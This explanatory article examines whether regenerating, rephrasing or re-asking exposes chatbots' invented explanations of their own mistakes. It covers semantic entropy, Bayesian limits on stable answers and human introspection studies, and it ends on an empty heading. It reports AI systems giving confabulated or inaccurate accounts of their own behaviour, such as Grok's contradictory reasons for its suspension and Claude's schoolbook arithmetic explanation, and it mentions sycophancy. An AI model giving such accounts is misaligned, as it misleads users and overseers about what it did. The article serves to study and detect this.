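# Re-asking and resampling as checks on chatbots' explanations of themselves

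## What a chatbot's self-explanation is and what asking again can test

A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. "Model" here means a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. People mostly ask for a self-explanation after a mistake, such as when a customer wants to know why a shop's chatbot misquoted the rules or an engineer wants to know why an agent deleted a file. The reply usually reads well, but it may be invented, and readers can't tell from the wording whether it is.

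Users and investigators check a chatbot's explanation of itself by regenerating it, rephrasing the question, pressing the model in the same conversation, asking in a new one, or rerunning the original task with the stated cause changed. Each check changes some of what goes into a reply and leaves the rest alone, so interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how a model produces a reply.

### How a model draws a reply

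A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the step for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters each choice. If a token w has the score s(w) and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

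p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose only three candidates matter and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and under 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero the top candidate takes everything. Chatbots can run with some randomness left in, which Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, describe as a way to imitate the variety of human writing.

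Two replies to the same question can therefore differ, and a small early difference can grow because the model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. For example, an explanation that happens to open with "I confused" has to name two things that someone could confuse, while one that opens with "The policy" is more likely to blame the policy.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, traces the remaining differences to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens have nearly equal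 scores, that difference can change which one the model chooses. Someone using a hosted chatbot therefore can't count on an exact repeat, even if they control every setting.

### Context, sessions and the regenerate button

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines a model's context as all the text the model can reference while it generates a response, including the response so far. This includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and text the user may never see, such as the operator's standing instructions, documents and the results of software tools.

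A chatbot's model runs only when it receives a request, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". When a customer types "why did you say that?", the software sends the earlier conversation again with the new question at the end, and the model processes all of it. A session is one such conversation. A fresh session is a new conversation whose context contains nothing from the old one except what the user pastes in. Some products carry stored notes about a user between conversations, so a new chat in those products is not fresh in this sense. A regenerate button discards the latest reply and draws another. If the product sends exactly the same context again, this is resampling, and only the draw changes. Re-asking is the broader term, and covers asking the question again in the same or different words, in the same or another session.

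The text a user sees can differ from the text the model receives. Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer. Anthropic says that the software keeps this reasoning in the context for later turns by default with its newer models, but removes it with older ones. An older model that is asked "why?" therefore can't see the reasoning that led to its answer. In long conversations, the software can also drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary.

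### An invented case, and four words for talking about it

In an invented example, a shop gives its chatbot a policy with a 30-day window for refunds and a 60-day window for exchanges. The chatbot tells a customer that the refund window is 60 days. When the customer asks why, it replies that it confused the two windows.

That explanation is plausible because it sounds right to a reader, but it is faithful only if it names what actually drove the behaviour. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *From Plausible to Actionable* and warn that a convincing explanation may be unfaithful. The shop's chatbot might have produced "60 days" because its training data held many policies with 60-day refunds. Or the customer might have written "I've got two months, haven't I?", and the model went along with it. Researchers call this tendency to follow what the user seems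 to believe or want sycophancy. In either case, the chatbot could still have replied that it confused the two windows.

A confabulated explanation is a plausible account produced without access to what caused the behaviour, and without intent to deceive. The word comes from the study of people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments, reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably were not the causes. Pantsar and Fabry object to using "confabulate" for chatbots' factual mistakes, because they think metaphors taken from the human mind mislead people about the machine. The definition above covers only how an account is produced, not whether a chatbot has a mind or what goes on in it.

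"Confabulated" and "unfaithful" mean different things, because a confabulated explanation can still be correct. Someone who never saw the conversation, given only the shop's policy and the wrong answer, would probably also guess that the chatbot mixed up the windows, and they may well be right. A model can reach a correct explanation in the same way, by working it out from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, defines introspection as requiring a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state it describes, so a lucky guess meets only the first requirement.

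### Whether there is anything to recover

The first reason to be suspicious of a chatbot's self-explanation is that the chatbot can produce one from the visible text alone. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes opening a new chat and bringing up ChatGPT's earlier advice to hire a giraffe as a startup's chief executive. No such conversation had taken place, but ChatGPT apologised. Since there was no past decision to apologise for, the apology can only have come from the prompt and the model's training.

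*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) supports the same conclusion more systematically, though less firmly than the researchers suggest. They had six leading models judge the ages of writers, then revealed the correct answers and asked the models to explain their reasoning. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the one most influenced by it. The researchers conclude that such explanations are better read as a kind of plausible text than as a readout of the process. But that model's diagnosis may have been correct. The model gave it after the reveal, when its error was already in the context, so it is hard to tell whether the model inferred the bias or recalled it.

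In the usual chatbot design, the model's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the software sends a conversation again, the model recomputes nearly the same states it had while answering, with small differences from rounding, or reads them from a stored copy (the cache). So if all the earlier text is still there, some of what drove the answer might be there too.

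Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested whether models use state stored while answering when they later explain the answer. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, let each model answer, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking for this report, they altered the cache, which holds the model's stored state for the earlier text. Deleting or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the report. They then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the state stored over the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report followed the copied state. The reports evidently depended on something left over from answering, which may record that the model used the document or only that a relevant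 document was available. The researchers also kept only runs in which the report matched the type of document, so an outsider who had read the document could have given the same reports.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly finds that when a model rates its confidence, it draws on a state that formed while it was answering, before anyone asked for a rating.

In one experiment, Lindsey forced a random word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey first planted a representation of bread in the model's internal state, at a point before the forced word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and in some replies it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A single reply could therefore contain both a claim that depended on an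 earlier internal state and an invented reason with no such support. Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection remain the norm.

Others doubt that results of this kind show models monitoring themselves at all. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated another of Lindsey's tests on four openly available models and added trials in which the prompt alone, with no planted state, pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported a planted thought in these trials too, as if they had noticed something odd without knowing what it was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another negative result, that models are no better at guessing their own sampling temperature than at guessing other models'. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help a second model predict what the first will do, and that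 the best ones correct about a third of the second model's wrong predictions. But an explanation could help in this way whether it came from memory or from good inference. The dispute is open, so for anyone using the checks, a self-explanation could be a partial recollection, a reconstruction from the page, or some of each.

### Why asking again might help

The checks rest on the same intuition as interviewing a witness twice. Someone who remembers a cause should name the same one each time, while someone who is making it up should change their story. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model given the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and that its self-explanations can vary too.

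Sometimes conflicting answers quickly reveal that a chatbot has invented an explanation. In August 2025, X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Afterward, one of Grok's replies tied the suspension to its statements about Israel and another denied that any suspension had happened, according to The Daily Beast's *X suspends its own chatbot after Grok spews hate speech again*. Musk wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool*. Because the suspension was X's act, Grok could not have found the cause in any earlier computation of its own.

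The intuition contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. Drift is strong evidence that an explanation was invented only if remembered explanations seldom drift, but for stability to be strong evidence of truth, invented explanations must seldom stay stable. Suppose an explanation is equally likely to be remembered or invented, and that remembered explanations stay stable in 90% of cases and invented ones in 80%. If the explanation drifts, the chance that it was invented rises from 50% to 67%, but if it stays stable, the chance that it was remembered rises only to 53%. Researchers can find the real rates only by measuring both on cases where they already know the cause.

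People who compare repeated explanations also have to decide what counts as drift. "I mixed up the two windows" and "I read the exchange period as the refund period" give the same cause in different words. To account for this, some researchers use semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording.

Four of the five checks only collect more explanations. The fifth, the counterfactual test, changes the factor the explanation cites, reruns the task and checks whether the behaviour changes. In the shop's case, that means removing the 60-day exchange window from the policy and asking about refunds again, enough times that the result doesn't depend on chance.

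| Check | What it holds fixed | What it varies | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating the explanation | The model and the whole context, including the question "why?" | The random draw | How many different causes the model gives from one and the same context |
| Rephrasing the question | The model and the conversation up to the question | The wording of "why?" | Whether the stated cause depends on how the user asks |
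| Asking again in the same conversation | The model and everything said so far | The context, which now also holds the first explanation and the user's challenge | Whether the model keeps to its account under pressure or moves towards the user's view |
| Asking in a fresh session | The model and whatever the user pastes in | The rest of the old context, which is gone | Whether the pasted text alone is enough to produce the same explanation |
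| Rerunning the task (counterfactual test) | The model and the rest of the task | The factor that the explanation cites | Whether the behaviour depends on that factor |

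## Regenerating the explanation and measuring how much it varies

Regenerating changes the least of the five checks. Only the random draw differs, so differences in the user's wording can't explain any disagreement between the replies. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against treating a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful. Comparing several regenerated replies shows how misleading any one of them could be.

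### How to run the check

Suppose the shop's owner wants to examine the chatbot's explanation for its 60-day refund answer. The owner keeps the conversation exactly as it stood when the customer asked "why did you say that?", including the chatbot's wrong answer and the policy and instructions that the customer never saw. Making the model answer the refund question again would be a different check. The owner then sends this text to the model n times and saves each reply without adding it to the conversation. Otherwise, the model would read earlier explanations before writing the next one, and the replies would no longer be independent.

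A customer can do a rough version of this with the regenerate button, but usually can't see the temperature or confirm that the product sends the same context each time.

The next step is to group the replies by meaning rather than exact wording, since two replies of any length are rarely identical. The usual rule is that two replies belong together if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "I confused the two windows" and "I mixed up the refund and exchange periods" imply each other. A person can group ten replies by hand. For larger batches, researchers use a second language model, which compares each reply in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

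### Two measures of spread

Suppose the n replies fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. Semantic entropy, in the version that needs only the text of the replies, is

H = −Σ (nᵢ/n) ln(nᵢ/n)

where the sum runs over the groups. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. H is zero if all the replies share one meaning, and reaches its maximum, ln n, if no two do. For ten replies the maximum is about 2.30. If the provider also reveals the probability of each token, researchers can weight every reply by its probability instead of counting all replies equally.

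Pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of replies in which both belong to the same group:

A = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The measure ranges from 0, when no two replies agree, to 1, when they all do. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use it to measure how often a model writes the same logical formula in five attempts. They point out that the measure is identical to a term in Fleiss's older statistic for agreement among human raters.

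Say the shop's owner draws ten explanations. Five say that the chatbot confused the two windows, three blame an outdated policy in its training data, and two say that 60 days is common industry practice. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

A = (5·4 + 3·2 + 2·1) / (10·9) = 28/90 = 14/45 ≈ 0.31

An entropy of 1.03 nats is equivalent to about 2.8 equally common explanations. Pairwise agreement is easier to picture. Two customers who each asked once would hear the same cause a little less than a third of the time.

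If the three causes exclude one another, at most five of the ten replies are true, so a customer who read only one reply had at best an even chance of reading the real cause. This limit doesn't apply if two of the causes could both have contributed, and it gives no reason to prefer the most common explanation.

A cause that the model names 10% of the time will be missing from about 35% of ten-draw samples (0.9¹⁰), and its absence usually makes the entropy estimate too low. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared ten-draw estimates from five small open models with a reference based on a hundred draws, and found that the usual formula underestimates entropy on average. Their correction borrows a method from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once in a survey to estimate how many it missed. If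 k groups appear in n draws and f₁ of them contain a single reply, one estimate of the true number of meanings is kn/(n − f₁).

In the shop's case no group has just one reply, so the estimate stays at three. If the two "industry practice" replies had named two different causes, there would be four groups, two of them with one reply each, and the estimate would rise to 4·10/(10 − 2) = 5. McCabe and colleagues combined this count with a second estimate, based on how similar the replies are, and used the result to adjust the entropy. That brought the ten-draw figure closer to the reference for all 20 pairings of model and question set. Pairwise agreement is still noisy with ten draws, but it doesn't need such a correction, because its average over many samples equals the true chance that two fresh replies agree.

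### Semantic entropy in 2024 and since

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at Oxford developed semantic entropy to catch factual errors, not false explanations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), they tried to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, given identical instructions, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

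They call such errors confabulations, but their definition requires the errors to vary. A confabulated explanation has to be made without access to the cause, but it doesn't have to vary, so their method would miss a chatbot that gives the same invented reason ten times out of ten.

They ran their main test on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and computed their entropy. They also drew one answer at low temperature, marked it right or wrong, and checked whether high entropy predicted wrong answers. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy scored an average AUROC of 0.790,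 against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wording.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception or its reasoning fails systematically. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who wasn't involved, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, saying that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space".

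Later tests on other models and questions have been much less favourable. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tried 13 detection methods on seven sets of tasks. On GPT-5.4, the newest of their four models, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The main problem was that the answers often didn't vary. For between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced a false answer, depending on the task, all ten replies had the same meaning, which makes the entropy zero.

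But some of that sameness came from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped replies whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were close, rather than testing whether the replies implied each other. Two answers that differ only in a year or in one digit of a cheque can have nearly identical embeddings. When the researchers used the graded similarities directly instead of grouping replies, the score on GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 for summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 for handwritten cheques. On the other five tasks it rose by less than 0.07 or not at all.

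Tests that did use two-way implication also gave low scores. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, compared with 0.825 for the best run of a detector that uses it as one of 31 signals. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports about 0.51 on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. That is a harsh test, because TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and Farquhar and colleagues had excluded such errors from the start.

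*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests a reason for the decline. As models get larger, errors that vary from draw to draw become much rarer, while errors repeated in every draw stay as common or become more common. If this pattern holds generally, larger models make fewer of the mistakes that semantic entropy is best at catching.

Researchers therefore now combine the method with other measures. In 11 of the 26 comparisons that Pawar and colleagues could score, the best or joint best detector was a classifier trained on both the spread of meanings and the token probabilities. Training it requires examples already marked as true or false. A customer with a regenerate button has neither the examples nor the probabilities, and can only see whether the replies differ. Differing replies are still a reason for doubt, but the later tests suggest that the customer learns little from matching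 ones.

All of these scores also depend on an answer key. Researchers could mark an answer about sotorasib as wrong because they knew the right one, but nobody has an answer key for why a chatbot said "60 days". The scores measure how well spread detects false facts, and we can't assume it detects false explanations equally well.

### What repeated explanations look like

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) made an early attempt to connect how much explanations vary with how faithful they are. They took 100 questions from each of five sets, mostly arithmetic word problems, and drew five explanations per question at temperature 1. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and others listed the most important words in the question. Explanations tended to be more faithful on the question sets where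 they varied less.

This is encouraging for the check, but the evidence is weak. The comparison uses only five averages from an old model, InstructGPT, and one of the five broke the pattern for the step-by-step explanations. The faithfulness test for the word lists also partly measured steadiness. The researchers swapped important words for synonyms and checked whether the synonyms appeared in the same places on the new list, so a model that always produced the same ranking would do well on both measures. Each draw also produced a new answer along with its explanation, whereas the shop's owner wants explanations of one fixed answer.

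Tanneru and colleagues also tried simply asking the model how confident it was in its explanation. Its answers averaged 94% and varied too little to separate good explanations from bad ones.

In a more recent study, answers to "why" questions varied more than answers to "what" questions, although the model wasn't explaining itself. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, gave DeepSeek-V3 a published paper about a computer simulation of shop staff and had it fill in a 44-question form about the paper's use of data. They repeated this in eight separate contexts and scored how similar the answers were across all 28 pairs of runs. The average similarity was 0.921 for the factual question, 0.750 for descriptive questions such as which data the study used, and 0.551 for explanatory questions such as why its authors had chosen those data.

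Only one question was factual, asking for the paper's publication details, and 13 were explanatory. The similarity score measures overlap in topic, so 0.551 doesn't mean that the runs gave the same reason 55% of the time. Siebers and Frantz see the gap as natural, since the model can answer a descriptive question by pointing to a passage but has to construct an account to answer an explanatory one. Two of the least stable questions asked why something was absent or unused, and papers often don't include the reason. Siebers and Frantz suggest that variation there may reflect information missing from the text. A chatbot explaining its own mistake is often in a similar position, because the conversation shows what it said but seldom contains the reason.

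The age-guessing study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, is closer to the shop's case because the models explained answers they had already given. It contains 603 self-explanations from six models, one per session, all written after the model had learned the three writers' real ages. Its author, Brianne Lee, searched them for three features: the word stem "stereotyp-", an opening that thanks the user, and phrases that blame the text or the setup for the error.

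| Model | Explanations | Contain "stereotyp-" | Open with thanks | Blame the text or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 114 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 113 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 114 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 114 | 68 | 108 | 3 |

DeepSeek V4 used the stem in 60% of its explanations and GPT-4o in under 2%, although both had the same three texts to explain and both did poorly on the task. Models evidently differ a good deal in how they explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 also didn't explain itself the same way each time, using the stem in 68 explanations and omitting it from 46.

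These counts don't measure resampling, because the sessions differed in more than the random draw. Lee changed the instructions and the order of the texts between sessions, and the models' original guesses varied. In the sessions without any added framing, Claude Fable 5 matched all three writers correctly 33 times out of 36, so it often had no mistake to explain, while DeepSeek V4 did so 3 times out of 42. That difference in accuracy may account for some of the gap between their counts. The word search would also miss an explanation that said "I assumed that formal writing meant an older writer", and it would count one that used the word about something else. Lee worked alone, with three short texts on one topic, and no second person checked the coding.

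### When honest explanations vary

Replies can differ even when all of them are true, most simply when an error has several causes. The shop's chatbot might have said "60 days" both because the policy contained a 60-day exchange window and because the customer had suggested two months. One reply could correctly mention the policy and another the customer's suggestion.

Farquhar and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with longer texts. They had GPT-4 write short biographies, and when they resampled a sentence, one version would describe the person's family and another the person's profession. These versions differed in which fact they gave, but they didn't contradict each other. The researchers solved this by splitting each biography into single claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and measuring how much the answers varied. The shop's owner could similarly list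 every cause that appears in any reply and check whether the replies contradict each other or only leave things out.

Differences in level of detail can also mislead the method. In one of the Oxford group's examples, a model sometimes gave the launch of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The exact date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two-way rule put the answers in different groups and the method flagged a correct answer. The rule would also separate "I misread the policy" from "I confused the two windows". A looser rule that accepted implication in one direction would group these two together, but it would also group "I misread the policy" with every other misreading, including ones that contradict each other.

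Grouping by meaning is supposed to remove differences in wording, but how well it does so depends on the tool. Liu sorted ten replies to each of 790 questions in two ways. Grouping by shared pairs of words put all ten replies in one group for 40% of the questions, while grouping by embeddings did so for 79%.

A person who sorts by hand also has to make choices. The shop's owner might decide that "outdated policy in training" and "common industry practice" are the same explanation, since a chatbot could know industry practice only from its training. The ten draws would then split five to five, the entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.69, and the agreement would rise from 0.31 to 0.44, even though the replies hadn't changed. It is safer to write down what counts as the same cause before reading the replies.

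### What can hide the variation

A low temperature makes replies more alike without making them more accurate. Suppose a single early word decides which cause the shop's chatbot names, and at temperature 1 the three causes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At temperature 0.2 these become about 92%, 7% and 1%. There is then about a 43% chance that ten draws all name the confused windows, in which case the owner would record an entropy of zero even though the model's probabilities at temperature 1 had not changed.

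On the TruthfulQA questions, Liu found that all the replies to a question had the same meaning for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3, 40% at 1 and 38% at 1.5. Raising the temperature above 1 therefore revealed little further variation. Higher temperatures can also add variation that is unrelated to error. For the classifiers that Pawar and colleagues trained, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 improved the detection score from 0.634 to 0.706 on one set of questions, but reduced it from 0.700 to 0.461, worse than chance, on another.

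Training can make replies vary less, as a low temperature does, and a user can't undo it. Companies first train a model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then train it further to behave as an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people prefer. Liu compared the two stages of one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3. All ten replies meant the same thing for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the assistant. In a different model, Liu traced most of the change to the training on preferences. In other model families, the replies shared a single meaning for only 0.5% to 5.5% of questions after training, so the effect seems to depend on how each developer trains its models. Liu, an independent researcher working alone, tested small open models on questions of fact. It is unknown how strongly the training affects explanations from the big commercial chatbots.

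Explanations of mistakes may be especially prone to this, because chatbots learn set ways of responding to a complaint. DeepSeek V4 opened with thanks in 108 of its 114 explanations. Two of them picked at random match about 90% of the time on whether they open with thanks, but only about 51% of the time on whether they mention stereotyping. Skimming the openings would therefore make the explanations seem much more consistent than they were. The shop's owner should cut the thanks, the apology and the promise to do better from each reply before comparing them, and group only the sentences that name a cause.

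## Why the same explanation can come back every time and still be false

Suppose the shop's owner draws five explanations, and in all five the chatbot says it confused the two windows. Whether the owner should believe it depends on how often a made-up explanation would also have come back five times. The earlier example of remembered and invented explanations assumed a figure of 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, lets us calculate such a figure from its parts and see what more draws would add.

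### What five matching explanations are worth

Call an explanation grounded, as opposed to confabulated, if the model drew on some trace of what caused its behaviour. Let p be the chance that the explanation is grounded before any resampling, and g the chance that n draws all agree if it is. Suppose that a share s of confabulated explanations are fixed, meaning that the model tells the same story on every draw. For the rest, each later draw repeats the first story with chance r. The chance that n draws of a confabulated explanation all agree is then

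s + (1 − s)rⁿ⁻¹

and after n matching draws, the chance that the explanation is grounded is

P = pg / (pg + (1 − p)(s + (1 − s)rⁿ⁻¹))

Take some invented numbers: p = 0.3, g = 0.8, s = 0.4, r = 0.5 and n = 5. A confabulated explanation comes back five times out of five with a chance of 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5⁴ = 0.4375, so

P = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 · 0.4375) ≈ 0.44

Five matching explanations raise the owner's belief that the explanation is grounded from 30% to 44%, so it is still more likely to be confabulated. If the five draws disagree, the same rule lowers that belief to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.7 · 0.5625), or about 13%. The chance that the explanation is true is somewhat higher than the chance that it is grounded, because some confabulated explanations are correct guesses.

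Drawing more samples doesn't help much. The table compares the example with a case in which no confabulated explanation is fixed and the other numbers are the same.

| Matching draws | Belief if 40% of confabulated explanations are fixed | Belief if none are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 41% |
| 5 | 44% | 85% |
| 10 | 46% | 99% |
| 100 | 46% | nearly 100% |

As n grows, the term with r goes to zero and P approaches pg / (pg + (1 − p)s), which is about 46% here. Resampling alone could raise P above 90% only if fewer than 4% of confabulated explanations were fixed. If s were larger than g, a long run of agreement would make the explanation less likely to be true.

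Holding g at 0.8 is also generous, because a grounded explanation has more chances to vary in a longer run. If each later draw matches the first with a constant probability, a g of 0.8 at five draws falls to about 0.35 at twenty. Twenty matching draws would then lower belief slightly, from 30% to 27%, while any disagreement would raise it to 32%. At twenty draws, the owner learns almost nothing from checking only whether all the replies agree, and should look at how they split.

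### Draws from one model are not separate witnesses

Two witnesses who agree are persuasive if they saw the event from different places and never spoke, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Five answers sampled from one chatbot come from the same training and context, so they can all contain the same mistake. Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of what the chatbot tends to say, but it doesn't remove any bias in that tendency.

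There is no good estimate of s for self-explanations, and the nearest evidence comes from factual questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* counts an error as self-consistent if fifteen randomly sampled answers and the model's zero-temperature answer all have the same wrong meaning. On four open models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting wrong answers that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting wrong answers that repeated, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The low scores were almost inevitable because semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

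A classifier that read the models' internal states did better, but it also scored lower on the repeated errors than on the varying ones. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.5, so some of the repeated errors might have varied at a higher setting. They suggest that the repeated errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they didn't test either explanation.

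### When people agree on the wrong reason

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described how this happens in people. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

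Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed work by Latané and Darley, who had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Latané and Darley asked their subjects whether the other people had influenced them, putting the question tactfully, bluntly and in every other way they could think of. The subjects kept saying no. People who had only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

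An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows shows where such answers might come from. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details between readers, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters measured the actual effects by comparing the ratings of readers given different details. A separate group, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect their own judgment. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

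| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers' reports closely matched the guesses of observers who had no access to the readers' thinking, even on the three ratings where the reports were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theories about what causes what. On intelligence, the shared theory happened to be right, and the observers' guesses were as accurate as the readers' reports.

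Other psychologists reanalysed the experiment and argued that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. The correlations compare group averages, which can hide individuals who reported accurately. Even if some readers did have access, the experiment shows that people can agree closely on a reason without it.

A chatbot learns from text written by people who hold these theories. So every answer sampled from the shop's chatbot could repeat the obvious guess that it mixed up the two windows, whether or not it did.

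### The schoolbook account of a sum

Researchers can rarely compare a model's explanation with the computation behind it, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which they did. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of internal steps that run in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95.

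When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such explanations to guide it. It can therefore learn a method that people rarely describe and still give the standard explanation.

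If that is right, the model should mention carrying the 1 almost every time it regenerates the explanation, since written accounts of addition seldom describe any other method. But the published example is a single exchange, and Anthropic doesn't report regenerating the explanation, so the case documents a false explanation whose stability is only a prediction. Anthropic also says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model may have done some carrying that the researchers missed.

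Explanations of mistakes may work in a similar way. The training text contains many apologies from people who confused two things or overlooked a rule, as well as many articles about why chatbots make mistakes. A model could learn a few excuses from these and give the same one each time. This is a conjecture, and the arithmetic case supports it only by analogy.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) provides a little more support. In this study, language models tuned a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. The hardware effects that decided the results were mostly hidden from the models. Their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations of those changes were right. Chacón Sartori argues that a model falls back on prior knowledge when it can't observe the causes. Prior knowledge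 doesn't change between draws, so explanations built from it should be stable. However, the models were explaining how a compiler works, not their own behaviour, and in a second task with more visible causes, their explanations were right more often than their changes succeeded.

### How training narrows the replies

Training a model to be an assistant can make its replies less varied even when there is no correct answer to converge on. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. The difference was larger in models trained on human preferences, and changing the temperature or the prompt didn't remove it.

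In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a model's replies are when it is given the same request repeatedly. They used 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, drew 50 replies per request from each of 25 models at temperature 1, and compared the replies' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Pairs of unrelated replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

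That comparison makes the replies look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed replies from 43 of the models in the original project. They found that two replies to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they express different ideas, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness was real. It is unclear how much of it is peculiar to models, because neither group had usable human replies for comparison.

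Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model read 750 new metaphors about time, from 15 models, and label what each one compared time to. Among the 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. The chance that five of those replies picked at random would all compare time to a river is about 45%, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence about time. A model's most common explanation for a mistake could dominate in the same way, while the true cause appears rarely or not at all.

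### Consistent models and repeated mistakes

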